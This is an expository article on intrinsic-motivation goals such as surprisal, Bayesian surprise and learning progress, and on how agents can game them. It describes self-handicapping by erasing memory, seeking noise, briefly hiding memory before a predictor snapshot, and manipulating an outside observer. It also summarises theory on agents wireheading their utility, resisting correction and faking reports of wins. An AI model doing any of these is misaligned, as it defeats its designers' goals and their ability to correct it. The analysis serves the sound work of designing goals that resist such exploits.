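# Goals defined by what a bounded observer cannot predict, and how agents game them

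## What a goal of being unpredictable has to specify

Some goals for artificial agents reward unpredictability. A program exploring a maze may receive a bonus for every unfamiliar room, an automated scientist for every result it did not expect, and a random number generator for output that nobody can guess. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward, researchers use such goals, which they call intrinsic motivation, to keep an agent exploring when its task rarely provides rewards. In early examples from 1990, a neural network predicted what an agent would sense next, and the agent's reward grew with the network's error. This reward relied on the assumption that a predictor with large errors would improve, which *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) calls optimistic.

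The predictor in that design belonged to the agent. A poor predictor makes more errors, so the reward gave the agent no reason to acquire a good one. How widely this problem applies depends on whether goals such as "seek novelty", "be surprising" or "produce randomness" can be stated without saying who is predicting. Everyday speech leaves the predictor out, but the mathematics almost always includes one. Kolmogorov complexity, the one standard measure that seems to leave it out, in effect assumes an observer with unlimited time.

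### Surprise and complexity on short strings

The surprisal of an outcome x, in bits, is −log₂ P(x), where P(x) is the probability a predictor gave x. A predictor that treats every bit as a fair coin toss gives the string 0101 a probability of 1/16, so the string's surprisal is 4 bits. A predictor that expects alternating bits, and is unsure only whether they start with 0 or 1, gives it a probability of 1/2, so its surprisal is 1 bit. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013) point out in *Novelty or Surprise?* that the textbook formula always assumes a model or a context, though it does not mention one.

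Entropy is the average surprisal of a source's output for a predictor that knows the source's true probabilities. Four fair coin tosses have an entropy of 4 bits. A source that emits 0101 half the time and 1010 the other half has an entropy of 1 bit.

Most predictors do not know the true probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures what their ignorance costs. If the source follows P and the predictor believes Q, then KL(P‖Q) is the sum over all x of P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x)). For the coin-toss predictor facing the alternating source it comes to 3 bits. That predictor's average surprisal is 4 bits: 1 bit of entropy, which no predictor could avoid, plus 3 bits for having the wrong model. The same sum holds in general:

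average surprisal = entropy of the source + KL(P‖Q)

KL divergence can also compare an observer's beliefs before and after an observation, in which case it is called information gain or Bayesian surprise. Suppose an observer thinks a source is equally likely to alternate or to toss coins. The table gives two scores for the same events, with the new belief as the first argument of the KL divergence.

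| What the observer sees | Surprisal | Change of belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0101 as the first block | 1.8 bits | 0.5 bits |
| 0010 as the first block | 5 bits | 1 bit |
| Any block after 0010 | 4 bits | 0 bits |

Once the block 0010 has ruled out alternation, the observer has nothing left to learn about the source, but every later block still carries 4 bits of surprisal. Barto and colleagues give the usual example, a television showing static. Each frame has very high surprisal, while the viewer's Bayesian surprise fades to nothing.

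Probability does not capture everything people mean by surprise. Barto and colleagues repeat an example from the theorist Günther Palm, in which a state lottery draws 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. This draw is exactly as probable as 5, 11, 19, 26, 34, 41 but far more startling, because it has such a short description. Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), measures description length as the length of the shortest program that outputs the string x and halts. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use it to explain the sense in which 1001011100 is more random than 0101010101, although a fair coin produces both equally often. The choice of programming language shifts K(x) by a constant, which can exceed the difference between strings this short. The difference is clear at a million bits, where a few dozen characters of code will print "01" half a million times, but a million coin tosses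 almost always need a program of about a million bits. The chance that a string of coin tosses has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself is below one in a thousand.

K(x) implicitly assumes an observer with unlimited time, because the shortest program may run for any length of time, although the definition mentions no agent, memory or probability. This matters for pseudorandom generators, which are fast programs that stretch a short random seed, say 128 bits, into a million bits that no efficient test can tell from coin tosses. The numerical library JAX, for example, makes its random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. Anyone who has the seed can predict every bit. An observer with unlimited time could find the seed by trying them all, and K(x) is correspondingly small, at most about the length of the seed plus the generator. To an observer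 with neither the seed nor unlimited time, the string looks like noise, provided that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. The primer *Pseudorandom Generators* concludes that randomness in this sense is "subjective to the observer".

### One sentence, many goals

A goal that rewards unpredictability has four parts: a source of data, a reference predictor (the one whose failures count), a score, and a way to add up scores over time. This is a working division, not a published standard, but it explains why two groups can both "reward surprise" and build agents with different goals.

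*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a large language model proposes hypotheses about a dataset, then writes and runs code to test them. Before and after showing the model each result, the system asks it many times whether the hypothesis is true, and converts the share of "true" answers into a probability distribution over how well the data support the hypothesis. The reward depends on how that distribution changes, and a search procedure favours the kinds of hypothesis that changed it before.

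The agent partly controls its source of data here. The dataset stays the same, but the model picks which hypotheses to try. A maze explorer has more control because it chooses what it sees next, and a generator of random strings writes the data itself. *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026) removes this control by scoring the agent on a fixed test distribution that it cannot select, alter or inspect.

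The reference predictor in AutoDiscovery is the language model, with its beliefs unchanged since training. Human experts reviewed more than 500 hypotheses and were surprised by only about two-thirds of the findings that surprised the model. The model's beliefs also don't take its own discoveries into account, so after confirming one hypothesis, it can be just as surprised by a close variant. A follow-up, *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026), changed only the predictor, by showing the model the 25 most similar earlier hypotheses and their results before asking for its prior belief. In runs of 200 hypotheses, the original predictor registered 85 surprises on average and the informed one about 53. The update removed more than half of the old surprises and introduced some new ones, for a net fall of about 37%. Neuroscience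 experts judged that earlier findings were informative about 13 of 44 supposed surprises in their field, and social science experts judged the same of 8 of 32 in theirs. These judgments support the correction but suggest a somewhat smaller one.

Changing the search's reward from the original kind of surprise to informed surprise did not affect how many informed surprises it found. The number rose, by about 31% on average, only after Agarwal and colleagues changed how the search picked its next hypothesis, which it had previously done at random. A weak optimiser may behave in much the same way under a good goal and a bad one, but that doesn't show that a badly defined goal is harmless, because a stronger optimiser is better able to exploit the difference.

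Of the things the goal has to specify, the score offers the widest choice. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) collects 18 mathematical definitions of surprise from neuroscience and machine learning, all of which depend on an agent's belief. Some always rank events in the same order, such as surprisal and one minus the event's probability. Bayesian surprise can rank them differently, because it depends on the whole belief and not just on the probability of what happened. Its value also depends on which belief comes first in the KL formula. AutoDiscovery and the survey *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) put the new belief first, while *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* puts the old belief first. With the old belief first, the string 0010 in the table above earns an infinite score, because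 it rules out a hypothesis that the observer had considered plausible.

The choice of threshold also changes the goal. The 2025 version of AutoDiscovery counts a surprise only when the model's average belief crosses 0.5, while the 2026 version counts any change of at least 0.3. A shift from 0.55 to 0.45 is therefore a surprise only in the 2025 version, and a shift from 0.55 to 0.95 is a surprise only in the 2026 version.

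Novelty also needs a reference, but it can be a memory instead of a forecast. Barto and colleagues define novelty relative to what an observer has stored and surprise relative to what it expected. Meeting a neighbour in a foreign city is surprising, for example, but the neighbour is not new. *Novelty is not surprise*, a study of people making sequences of choices, found that they used novelty to decide where to explore and surprise to adjust how fast they learned. An agent could count past encounters instead of using a predictor, but in a large world almost nothing repeats exactly. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) observe in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* that the count then depends on a model of which things are similar enough to be treated as the same.

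One possible score is compression progress, the number of bits an agent saves when it finds a shorter encoding of its past observations. Finzi and colleagues propose measuring the structure, excluding noise, that an observer with limited time can extract from data. Both scores depend on finding patterns, so a screen of random static scores low on both, even though its surprisal is high.

Finally, the goal has to specify how to score prediction errors. It may add up every error or reward only improvement, and it may or may not penalize the agent for getting worse. Without a penalty, an agent can forget a fact, learn it again and collect the reward twice, which is why Mittal and Gupta insist on counting negative progress.

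### Self-handicapping and two other exploits

Self-handicapping means raising one's score by making the reference predictor worse, for example by deleting memory or cutting computation. Suppose an agent is scored by surprisal under its own model and has learned that its source alternates. Each four-bit block then scores 1 bit. If the agent erases what it learned and goes back to treating the bits as coin tosses, the same blocks score 4 bits each, even though nothing in the world has changed. The agent could score even higher with a model that gives the coming string a probability near zero, because the string's surprisal would then be very large.

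An agent can also feed its predictor noise without changing the predictor. If it switches from the alternating source to coin flips, it again scores 4 bits per block, this time with a model that nobody could improve. Or it can run a pseudorandom generator and present the output, which only looks complex, as a million bits of surprise.

The formula for average surprisal separates these cases. Mittal and Gupta use it to limit the reward for noise under their own scheme; applying it to the exploits is an inference. Noise raises the entropy of the source. Self-handicapping raises the KL term and leaves the entropy unchanged. The generator's output also has a large KL term, because a 128-bit seed supplies at most 128 bits of entropy while the observer's surprisal is about a million bits. But the observer is no worse at predicting than before, and no other efficient observer without the seed would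 do noticeably better.

An agent can game the goal by damaging its own predictor or by seeking out static, and these problems need different remedies. Measuring surprise with a frozen copy of the predictor stops the agent from gaining by damaging its own, but static will always be unpredictable to the frozen copy. Rewarding changes in belief removes the gain from static, but the agent can still gain reward by forgetting things and relearning them.

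Self-handicapping can also arise with goals that don't involve sensory prediction. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, distinguishes objectives that apply to any agent from "subjective" ones, which depend on features of the agent itself. His example rewards an agent for doing better than it expected. Summed over time, the reward equals V − V̂, where V is the true value of the agent's plan and V̂ is the agent's own estimate of it. Gershman requires the estimate to stay fixed or change slowly while the agent computes its errors, because those errors also update the estimate. The formula suggests a further reason for this requirement, since an agent free to set V̂ could raise its reward by underestimating its plan's value.

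If a goal of being unpredictable names an outside observer, it also has to require that observer to pay attention. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), the observer is a research student who judges another laboratory's papers, and the definition requires the student to read them.

### Tests for a definition

Three questions apply to every definition of this kind. Does the score rise when the agent gets worse at predicting? Can the agent get the score with little effort from something nobody wanted, such as static or the output of a short program? And can anyone compute the score in practice?

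Surprisal under the agent's own model is easy to compute when the model gives explicit probabilities, but it fails both tests. Kolmogorov complexity passes the first test, because damaging an agent's predictor doesn't change the length of the shortest program for a given string. It fails the second, because anyone can produce strings of near-maximum complexity by flipping a coin. It also fails on the practical question, because no program can compute the complexity K(x) of every string x. An agent can prove that K(x) is small by giving a short program that prints x, but its ability to prove that K(x) is large is limited. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved that every consistent formal system has a limit L such that it cannot prove K(x) > L for any particular string. Finzi and colleagues note that on typical machines L is often no more than a few thousand, although nearly all long strings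 exceed it.

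## How an agent gains by weakening its own predictor

Suppose a world repeats the eight bits 00010111 forever. Each of the eight possible three-bit windows occurs exactly once per cycle (counting the two that run into the next cycle), so three consecutive bits always determine the next one. Two consecutive bits are never enough, because each two-bit window occurs twice per cycle, once before a 0 and once before a 1.

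| Last two bits | Next bit if a 0 came before them | Next bit if a 1 came before them |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 |

A predictor with this table and three bits of memory incurs 3 bits of surprisal while finding its place in the cycle, and none after that. With only two bits of memory, its best prediction gives 0 and 1 probability 1/2 each, so every step adds 1 bit of surprisal. If an agent's score is the surprisal under its own model, deleting one bit of memory raises its total over 1,000 steps from 3 bits to about 1,000. The source has almost no entropy, so nearly all of the gain is KL divergence.

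Deleting more memory adds no surprise, since the stream is also indistinguishable from fair coin flips to a predictor with one bit of memory or none. But the contents of the remaining memory do matter. A predictor could use its two bits to count to four instead of recording the last two bits. The first and fifth bits of the cycle are both 0, and the fourth and eighth are both 1, so this counter would predict half the stream, and the total surprise would be only about 500 bits. An agent that maximises surprise would therefore avoid the counter.

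The agent gains much less if it erases the table but leaves the memory intact. Each three-bit window appears within eight steps, so a learner that expects a fixed rule relearns the table with about 8 bits of prediction loss. To make the gain last, the agent has to repeat the erasure or reduce its capacity to learn.

An agent could score even more by making deliberately wrong forecasts. A designer could prevent this by requiring the best forecast that the predictor's memory allows, but the two-bit predictor still meets that requirement because its forecasts are the best it can make.

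### What the theory of self-modification covers

Whether a capable agent would choose to forget depends on how it evaluates changes to itself. In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that intelligent systems tend to protect their goals, because an agent that still has a goal tomorrow is more likely to achieve it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalize this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and look for the conditions under which it fails.

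In Everitt and colleagues' model, an agent acts at each step and receives a percept (whatever its senses deliver). A utility function u gives each history of actions and percepts a value between 0 and 1. The agent uses its belief ρ to assign probabilities and maximises the expected sum of future utilities, with each step's utility discounted by a factor γ below 1 relative to the step before. Every action also has a second part, which can replace the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) or its utility function from the next step on. The table lists three ways of valuing an action and the main risk the researchers associate with each.

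| Value function | Value of an action at time t | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[uₜ₊₁(h) + γV(h; π)] | The agent adopts a trivial goal and cares only about surviving |
| Ignorant | E[uₜ(h) + γV(h; π)] | The agent damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | E[uₜ(h) + γV(h; πₜ₊₁)] | The agent resists correction |

Here h is the history after the action and the next percept, π is the policy under evaluation, and πₜ₊₁ is the policy the action puts in force. V is the value of everything later. The ignorant and realistic versions keep computing V with today's utility function.

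A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have by then. Theorem 14 states that its best plan is to install a utility function that always returns 1. No discounted sum of utilities can exceed 1/(1−γ), and this plan achieves that maximum whatever happens in the world. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its utility permanently to 1, after which it has no reason to play well.

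An ignorant agent evaluates plans by its current goal but assumes that its current policy will keep choosing its actions. It therefore assigns the same value to two plans that differ only in a self-modification (Theorem 15), so it has no reason either to wreck its own circuits or to avoid wrecking them.

A realistic agent also uses its current goal, but it accounts for how a changed policy will act differently. According to Theorem 16, if its first policy is optimal by this standard, every later policy it adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function. The proof is by induction. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and considers a new policy that would act badly after some percept. The belief ρ gives every percept positive probability, so this one bad reaction makes the new policy worth strictly less than the original, and the agent rejects it. A realistic chess player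 leaves the bug alone, because a future self that was content with any move would win fewer games.

Hibbard (2012) had already proved a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions*. His Proposition 4 concerns an agent that changes its policy only for a strict improvement, discounts the future at a constant rate and runs a program that the environment can neither read nor alter. This agent never modifies itself, because its policy already picks the best available combination of action and successor after every history. Everitt and colleagues drop the condition of strict improvement and show that even an agent that breaks ties arbitrarily makes only harmless changes. They note that Hibbard's weaker statement is also true of ignorant agents.

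### A goal that refers to the agent's own predictor

These results need an assumption that a goal of being surprised can violate. Assumption 8 of Everitt and colleagues requires the agent's belief and every utility function to depend only on what the agent did in the world and what it perceived, not on how it modified itself. A goal of winning at chess meets this requirement, but a goal of maximizing surprisal under the agent's current predictor does not. For example, two histories can have the same actions and the same bits from the 00010111 world, but differ because the agent deleted a bit of its memory in one of them. The next step has a utility of 1 in that history and 0 in the other.

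The following is an inference, not one of the paper's theorems. A realistic agent with this utility function expects a value of about 0 if it leaves its memory alone and nearly 1/(1−γ) if it deletes the bit, which is 100 when γ is 0.99. So it deletes the bit without changing its goal. The ignorant agent is no longer indifferent, since Theorem 15 relies on the same assumption. In effect, the goal has the same flaw as the hedonistic value function, because it measures each future moment by a standard that the agent can change before that moment arrives.

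A tendency to preserve goals makes this worse. Everitt and colleagues warn that if designers give a realistic agent the wrong utility function and later try to replace it, the agent will resist. An agent that had learned to gain utility by forgetting would defend the goal that rewarded forgetting. They also warn that a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring, since exploration imposed by a designer usually lowers expected utility. Making surprise part of the utility function gives the agent a reason to explore, but if its own predictor measures the surprise, forgetting may yield more utility than exploring.

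Hibbard notes that an agent can't use its existing model to look ahead and rate a more accurate one. It has to find the better model by looking back over its history, and his framework builds in this kind of learning. Hibbard does not discuss the reverse case, but an agent can foresee the reward for weakening its predictor more easily than the reward for a discovery it has not yet made. An agent that knows the 00010111 cycle, for example, can calculate exactly how a two-bit predictor would do on it.

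A goal that rewards correct predictions creates the opposite incentive. In one of Hibbard's examples, an agent earns 1 whenever its last action matched the current value of a variable it observes. The agent can predict this variable with certainty three times out of four and has to guess the rest, so it averages 0.875. If it overrode its own sensor, it would have to guess every time and its average would fall to 0.5, so it keeps the sensor working.

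An agent can weaken its predictor without becoming less capable in other ways. If the predictor that sets its score is separate from the model it plans with, the agent could damage the predictor and leave the planning model intact. It would then score 1,000 bits of "surprise" on a stream that it could reproduce in full. A designer who looked only at the agent's performance on other tasks would not notice the damage.

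### Live, frozen and outside predictors

With a live predictor, meaning the agent's own current one, an agent that learns the 00010111 cycle without tampering collects perhaps ten bits of surprisal and then nothing, so it has a reason to look elsewhere. A designer might try to preserve this incentive by penalising any tampering with the predictor. Everitt and colleagues chose not to penalise self-modification in general, partly because some changes are useful, such as faster code that behaves in the same way, and it may be hard to write a rule that allows only those. Such a penalty could also miss forgetting through ordinary learning, which their framework does not count as self-modification. Neural networks often lose old skills when they train on new data, so an agent might weaken its predictor just by choosing what to study.

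Using a frozen copy of the predictor in the goal removes the agent's incentive to damage its own predictor. The copy is a fixed function of what happens in the world, so the goal satisfies Assumption 8 and Theorem 16 applies again. But if the copy was made before the agent encountered the cycle and treats each step as a coin toss, the agent can keep earning 1 bit per step forever from a pattern it learned in the first dozen steps. AutoDiscovery's unchanging language model had the same problem with close variants of earlier results.

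Replacing the copy at intervals limits these stale rewards but gives the agent a new way to cheat. Suppose the system makes a new copy every 100 steps. An honest agent would collect about 100 bits before the first replacement and almost nothing afterwards. A dishonest one could briefly hide its third bit of memory, just before each copy is made, and restore it just after. It would still collect 1,000 bits over 1,000 steps.

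A designer can also fix the learning rule and let the predictor's knowledge grow. Everitt and colleagues mention a utility function of roughly this kind, 1 − ρ(h), which rewards histories to which the belief ρ assigns low probability (the next section covers the knowledge-seeking agents that use it). The rule ρ is fixed, but it uses the whole history, so its forecasts improve as evidence comes in. The agent can't gain by forgetting, because the model always supplies ρ with the full history. In practice, the designer would have to keep that history in a log the agent can't edit and run a second learner, about as capable as the agent, to read it. This might take about as much compute as running the agent twice.

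The remaining option is to count the surprise of an outside observer. The agent's own forgetting then has no effect on its score, and the goal again satisfies Assumption 8, since the observer is part of the world. But the agent can now act on the observer. An observer who remembers three bits and watches the whole stream will soon find nothing surprising in it. If the agent controls the display, it can show two consecutive bits from a random point in the cycle, ask the observer to predict the next one, and then jump to another random point. For the observer, the next bit is then equally likely to be 0 or 1 every time, as it would be if someone had cut the observer's memory.

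Theorem 16 does not protect against this, because it covers only changes that the agent makes to itself. Everitt and colleagues make the same point about the chess player, which might leave its utility function alone but alter the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened. Hibbard assumes that the environment cannot access the agent's program. An outside observer would need similar protection from the agent.

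### Forgetting on purpose

Philosophers and novelists have asked whether people who would find a very long life boring should similarly erase memories to make old pleasures new again. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues for this in *Goldfish Pool Immortality* (2014), which takes its title from a Neil Gaiman story about carp that forget everything within thirty seconds and so are always meeting strangers. A person with a bad memory can repeat even pleasures that normally happen only once, such as meeting someone for the first time. Schwitzgebel argues that anyone who imagines living forever as a human is already imagining this kind of forgetting, since a finite brain must eventually forget almost everything. He thinks a person could survive it as long as their personality and a few core memories stayed the same.

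He also guesses that one of the fish, if asked, would want to keep going. The fish's answer is weak evidence, for the same reason that a two-bit predictor's surprise is. A mind that has forgotten the previous laps cannot judge whether another one adds anything. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the fish's answer is a hedonistic evaluation, while a realistic evaluation would use the answer of the person deciding whether to become the fish.

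The most discussed fictional case is Peer, a man who lives as software in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994). A supervising program gives him new passions at random intervals. He has written more than 300 comic operas and spent 67 years studying the brain. Now he carves table legs, 162,329 so far, and can imagine nothing more satisfying. Peer does not have to forget the earlier legs to enjoy the next one. His enthusiasm resembles a change of utility function more than a loss of predictive ability, so he is closer to the chess player with the constant reward than to the goldfish.

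In *Complex Novelty* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky finds this passage horrifying. He argues that the next table leg teaches Peer nothing and that learning "uses up fun", since nobody can have the same insight twice. A faster learner would then run out sooner. Yudkowsky rejects as absurd the conclusion that Peer should become so stupid that every table leg is a fresh challenge. A chimpanzee can stay busy with tasks that would bore a person, but it will never discover what a Rubik's Cube can teach, such as how a fixed sequence of moves can swap a few pieces and leave the rest alone. Learning makes some problems too easy to be interesting, but it also makes harder ones solvable. If the supply of worthwhile problems grows with intelligence, as Yudkowsky believes, a person who gives up intelligence for novelty loses more than they gain.

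This argument depends on harder problems remaining. The 00010111 world has none, so an agent confined to it would lose nothing by forgetting. Yudkowsky admits that his evidence for an endless supply of deep insights is suggestive but not conclusive. One reader also disputed his view of Peer, pointing out that the supervising program picks tasks at random, so the table legs need not mean that Peer had run out of better things to do.

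In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), Yudkowsky treats novelty as something people value for its own sake and tries to define it. Playing the same level of a video game forever would be boring even if the colours changed slightly each time, because there would be nothing more to learn. Early in the essay, an activity is novel if it teaches insights "you didn't already know". Near the end, it has to teach insights "not previously possessed". These standards give different results only when someone's memory has been erased. If a person has forgotten how to solve the cube, learning it again meets the first standard but not the second, because they once possessed the solution. Applying the second standard requires a record that survives the erasure, much like the log that the agent cannot edit.

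Yudkowsky imagines a case in which forgetting would be tempting. He has a small fear, which he calls unreasonable, that if he fully understood how intelligence works, every problem would feel like the same procedure repeated. He would then have to choose between permanent boredom and deleting the knowledge along with all the memories that led to it, and he thinks the deletion would more or less destroy him as a person. Schwitzgebel's goldfish avoids this objection by keeping its core memories, but only if those don't include the knowledge that causes the boredom.

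The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses this question in *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book about life after technology has solved every practical problem. He distinguishes feeling bored, which people in such a world could switch off, from living a boring life. Peer never feels bored, but his life is boring. In a sentence that Kirkus Reviews quotes, Bostrom says that removing the feeling would have an ethical cost, since it would take people further from "the normative ideal that our attitudes should match reality". The same reasoning counts against deliberate forgetting. If someone erases their memory of *Hamlet* after each reading and is amazed by it the hundredth time, their amazement fits what they remember but not what has happened to them.

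Bostrom accepts that something can be good without being new. In passages quoted in Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* on Astral Codex Ten, he allows that a person might exhaust the interest of Shakespeare within a few decades, while the 162,330th cup of tea could be as good as one drunk a century earlier. If interest meant only novelty relative to what a person already knows, most lives would peak very early. Bostrom tells his imagined students that his lectures will probably never be as interesting to them as the toy xylophone they got when they turned one. He suggests that thinking at a more sophisticated level may compensate them, even if they now learn less in percentage terms.

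Some arguments against forgetting have little to do with novelty. A reader of Schwitzgebel's essay asked whether someone who keeps forgetting their spouse is really married. The reader was drawing on Kierkegaard's *Either/Or*, in which one character recommends the art of forgetting and another defends marriage. Schwitzgebel replied by distinguishing commitments that need progress from those that don't. A person who promises to count as high as possible fails if they forget at 30 and start again, but a goldfish that resolves to comment on other fishes' fins can keep its resolution every time. He conceded that a life without growth seems rather flat, which might be a reason to want a larger pool, with more variety before each forgetting.

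Whether the recovered novelty is real depends on why it was worth having. If the point is how an experience feels, the current mind is the right judge, and a person who forgets a melody and enjoys it afresh has not cheated. Several of Yudkowsky's readers said that they and many others are happy with repetition, so they may not need to forget at all. If the point is to understand more, erasing and relearning gains nothing, because the person ends up knowing what they knew before. Goals for artificial explorers and scientists are normally of this second kind, because their designers want discoveries, and rediscovering the same fact doesn't add a new one.

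Erasing a memory might not be enough. Alexander imagines people in Bostrom's world who have learned whether God exists and would rather live by faith. He suggests a zone where they could have the answer removed, along with enough intelligence to bring their IQ down to 100, so that they couldn't work it out again. Bostrom describes a gentler proposal in an interview with Bi (2025), *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*. In a very long life "ignorance might become a scarce commodity", so people might save some mysteries for later, like bottles from a rare vintage of champagne. Each mystery could surprise them only once, but they wouldn't have to damage their minds to enjoy it.

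## Noise, and the difference between being wrong and learning

An agent that cannot touch its own predictor can still collect surprise by finding something that no predictor could foresee. Rewards for prediction error make this easy. Suppose the reward is the squared difference between the agent's forecast and its next observation. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write the next observation as g + ε, where g depends on the world and the agent's action, and ε is noise that depends on neither. If the forecast is f, and the noise averages zero with variance σ², then

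average squared error = (g − f)² + σ²

Learning reduces the prediction error that comes from the agent's ignorance, but not the error that comes from noise. Suppose an agent's reward equals its prediction error. A corridor has no noise and a starting error of 4, while a wall of static has a noise variance of 3 and no pattern to learn. The agent prefers the corridor at first. Once it has learned the corridor, it gets no reward there, but the static still gives a reward of 3 at every step. The agent's preference for the static grows as it learns more about the rest of the world.

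In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues added a television to a simulated maze and gave the agent a remote control. The agent then took much longer to learn the way to the goal. Researchers now call this the noisy-TV problem. Hou and colleagues distinguish between a television that is already on, which the agent has to stay near, and one that the agent can switch on from anywhere.

Burda's group also proposed a partial remedy, random network distillation (RND). The agent tries to predict what a fixed, randomly initialised neural network will output for the next observation. The same observation always produces the same output, so the target contains no noise. But a screen of static almost never shows the same picture twice, so the predictor keeps receiving new inputs.

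### Rewarding a fall in error

Hou and colleagues propose Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), which rewards a fall in error instead of the error itself. The agent has two neural networks. One predicts the next observation and updates at regular intervals. The other learns how large an error the previous version of the first network would make in each situation. The reward is

expected log error before the last update − log error now

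The two terms are about equal in front of the static, so the reward averages near zero. In the corridor, an update that cuts the squared error from 4 to 1 gives a reward of ln 4, or about 1.4. If the predictor gets worse, the reward is negative. LPM is closely related to compression progress, which counts saved bits instead.

The simplest test used pictures of handwritten digits. One transition always led from a 0 to the same 0, and the other led from a 1 to a random picture of a digit from 2 to 9. LPM's reward for both fell to zero after about 150 steps. AMA, which subtracts an estimate of the noise from the prediction error, took about 400 steps to do the same and gave the random digits more reward for part of that time. EDT, which rewards distance from remembered observations, kept rewarding the random digits throughout.

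In a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit, EDT narrowly led without noise, visiting 1,276 places to LPM's total of about 1,269. LPM led when one wall showed static (1,434) and when standing still replaced the agent's view with a random photograph (1,340). LPM visited more places with noise than without, which suggests that differences of this size partly reflect chance.

A third test used a car in a valley. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and showed the agent random numbers. The table gives the share of 100 combinations of position and speed that each method reached, averaged over five runs.

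| What the method rewards | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among several models | 91% | 61% |
| Error on features the agent can control | 91% | 13% |
| Distance between successive states (EME) | 89% | 32% |
| Distance from remembered states (EDT) | 82% | 54% |
| Learning progress (LPM) | 77% | 67% |
| Error in copying a random network (RND) | 46% | 28% |
| Error minus estimated noise (AMA) | 33% | 13% |

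Noise reduced LPM's performance the least, but without noise it ranked fifth of seven. Its result with noise varied by about 15 points between runs, so its lead over the disagreement method is uncertain. LPM had the best score in four of six Atari comparisons. In *Space Invaders*, when idle actions triggered random pictures, LPM lost about 4% of its score, while EME, which had the best score without noise, lost its entire score.

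Hou and colleagues prove that an idealised version of LPM's reward is always at least a fixed multiple of the information gain. This is only a lower bound, so the reward can still be large when the gain is small. They chose not to reward information gain directly because that requires a probability distribution over models, which takes a lot of computation to maintain for an agent that sees images.

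### Three ways to seek knowledge

The theory of knowledge-seeking agents ignores this expense. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proposed an agent whose only aim is to explore its whole world. It starts with a set of hypotheses, each a complete account of how the world responds to actions. Hypothesis ν has weight w(ν) and gives a percept e the probability ν(e). The agent's own forecast is the weighted average

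ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) ν(e)

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) compares three rewards for a knowledge-seeking agent. Under Orseau's Square and Shannon rewards, the agent seeks percepts to which its model assigns a low probability ξ(e). The utility function 1 − ρ(h), which Everitt and colleagues mention, belongs to the same family. *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) introduced the third, the KL reward, under which the agent seeks changes in w, the weights it gives to possible environments.

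Suppose the agent is in a room with two tiles. One flips a fair coin and the other displays one of sixteen symbols at random, and the agent knows how both work. The room also has a door with a lamp behind it. The agent puts half its weight on hypotheses in which the lamp is on and half on hypotheses in which it is off. The table shows the average reward for looking at each tile and at the lamp.

| Reward for percept e | Coin tile | Lamp, first look | Lamp, later looks | Symbol tile |
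|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square: −ξ(e) | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.06 |
| Shannon: −log₂ ξ(e) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 4 bits |
| KL: fall in the entropy of w | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The KL agent is indifferent to the coin because of Bayes' rule, which multiplies the weight w(ν) of each hypothesis by ν(e)/ξ(e). Every hypothesis gives heads a probability of 1/2, so ξ(heads) is also 1/2, the ratio is 1, and no weight changes. When the agent sees that the lamp is on, the ratio is 1/0.5 = 2 for half of the hypotheses and 0 for the others, so the agent gains one bit.

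The Shannon agent earns one bit in both cases, because its expected reward is the entropy of ξ, which has two parts:

entropy of ξ = Σ w(ν) × entropy of ν + Σ w(ν) KL(ν‖ξ)

The first part is noise that would remain even if the agent knew which hypothesis was true, and the coin's bit is entirely of this kind. The second is the expected information gain, which accounts for all of the lamp's bit. The Square agent also cannot separate the two parts. Both agents look at the lamp at most once, and they prefer the symbol tile from the start if it is within reach.

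If every hypothesis is deterministic, the first part is zero, and the Shannon and KL agents expect the same reward. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that both agents eventually act optimally in every deterministic computable world. The KL formula alone therefore does not protect an agent from noise. An agent whose hypotheses include no random coins has to treat each flip as evidence about which deterministic world it is in.

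*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a trap for the Shannon agent that involves no random percepts. The agent has two hypotheses and two actions, and the world may end instead of responding. One action produces a percept only 10% of the time, but that percept reveals which hypothesis is true. The other produces an uninformative percept half of the time, the same one under both hypotheses. If the agent omits the chance of the world ending from its sum, the first action is worth 0.43 bits and the second 0.5 bits, so it picks the second and learns nothing.

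In Aslanides's demonstration "Hooked on noise", the agents start in a ten-by-ten grid, next to a tile that emits random percepts. He gave the tile so many possible percepts that each was less likely than anything the agents expected to see elsewhere. The Square and Shannon agents stayed to watch the tile, while the KL agent explored normally. Because he designed the tile as a trap, the demonstration doesn't show how often an agent would encounter one like it by accident.

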